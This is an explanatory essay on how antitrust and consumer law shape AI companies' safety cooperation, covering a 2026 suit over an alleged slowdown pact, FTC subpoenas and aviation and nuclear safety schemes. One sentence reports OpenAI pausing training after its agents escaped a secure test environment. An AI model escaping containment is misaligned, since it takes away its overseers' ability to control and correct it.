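Companies that cooperate on safety are also competitors, and competition law limits what they may agree on. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and improve safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

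*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on the companies' own public statements. The complaint also relies on a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

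The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, because rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. Altman's reply is a bigger problem for the defence. Amodei had written that the government would need to grant a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, and Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

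The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. OpenAI slowed down on its own that month, saying it was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped a secure test environment, according to another Fortune headline. But the plaintiffs oppose "collective restraint", which supporters of a slowdown say is necessary because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

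Some kinds of cooperation carry more legal risk than others. Felstead lists four concerns under American antitrust law: agreements that restrict output, set prices or divide up a market, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information. A joint pause looks most like a restriction on output. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak is much less risky, provided the companies do not also discuss their release plans. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing arrangements to comply with antitrust law.

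Felstead mainly argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies from useful cooperation even if they would win. Until 2024, the US competition authorities had joint guidelines recognising that consumers may benefit when competitors work together. Felstead suggests that Congress could protect specific safety work with a law modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research, and that regulators could publish new guidance.

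Accounts differ on how much protection the companies want. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

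Their suspicion is reasonable, since a slowdown would benefit companies that are already ahead. An exemption limited to named safety topics, with officials present and a public record, would be harder to abuse. Governments could convene the talks, as New Zealand and France did for the Christchurch Call, but an official's presence does not by itself make an agreement between rivals legal.

### How consumer law can reach a voluntary promise

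The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against companies that deceive the public. A claim is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company that falsely tells customers it follows a safety practice may therefore break the law, even though its promise was voluntary.

An FTC investigation can make companies produce internal records, which neither the Christchurch Call's advisory network nor the Paris Call's secretariat could do. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month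 that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation is not a finding that either company deceived anyone.

This power works best on precise promises. If a company had told users they could appeal removals and then offered no appeals, the FTC would have a clear case. It could do almost nothing with a promise as vague as the Paris Call's. A promise made to a foreign government at a summit might also fall outside the agency's authority, unless the company repeated it to customers.

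Companies could respond by making their promises vaguer, and many AI safety frameworks are already too vague to test. Lawmakers can prevent this by specifying what a company must publish, so that it cannot avoid liability by saying less.

### Voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power

Airlines and nuclear plants have run voluntary safety schemes for decades. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that these schemes were key to making both industries safer, and they draw eight lessons for AI bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. In both industries, however, the schemes operated alongside regulators who could inspect and punish.

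A 1938 law created a public authority for American aviation, with its own air safety board. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how, almost 60 years later, in 1997, industry, labour and government organisations formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to look for dangerous patterns in data and reports before a crash happened. The team's members include the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines. The closest equivalent in AI would be a shared collection of near misses that developers, employees and a regulator could study together.

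Auditors could look for similar warning signs inside a single company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they ask whether staff search for hidden weaknesses, not just whether the company has a safety policy.

Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It sends teams to inspect its members' plants and grades them. Operators had a financial reason to accept this, which Reddy explains by starting from a problem that frontier AI shares. A serious accident can cost far more than the company responsible owns. If p is the probability of an accident, L the loss it causes and A the company's assets, then

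expected cost to the company = p × min(L, A)

Suppose a company has assets of $10 billion and an accident would cost $100 billion. Halving the damage to $50 billion saves the company nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. Cutting the probability of the accident from 2 percent to 1 percent reduces society's expected loss by $1 billion but the company's by only $100 million. The company therefore has too little reason to spend money on safety.

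American law partly corrects this by requiring every reactor operator in the country to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the worst-run plant, and to let other operators inspect its own.

The institute does not publish its grades, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects the plants, publishes its results and can shut a plant down. Nobody had comparable powers over the Christchurch Call's supporters, so when the advisory network withheld its reports, the public had nothing equivalent to read. The institute's example therefore does little to justify the supporters who objected to publishing those reports.

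Conditions in AI are less favourable in other ways. When the institute began, most American power companies served separate regions and did not compete for customers, while AI companies compete fiercely. Engineers also had a better understanding of how a reactor could fail than anyone yet has of frontier models.

There are also too few qualified inspectors, although *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that independent laboratories for testing consumer products grew up once there was enough demand. In other industries, some of that demand came from governments that required approval before a product went on sale. The White House accord now creates some demand for AI auditors, but the companies choose and pay them. There is also no law that requires one developer to help pay for another's accident.
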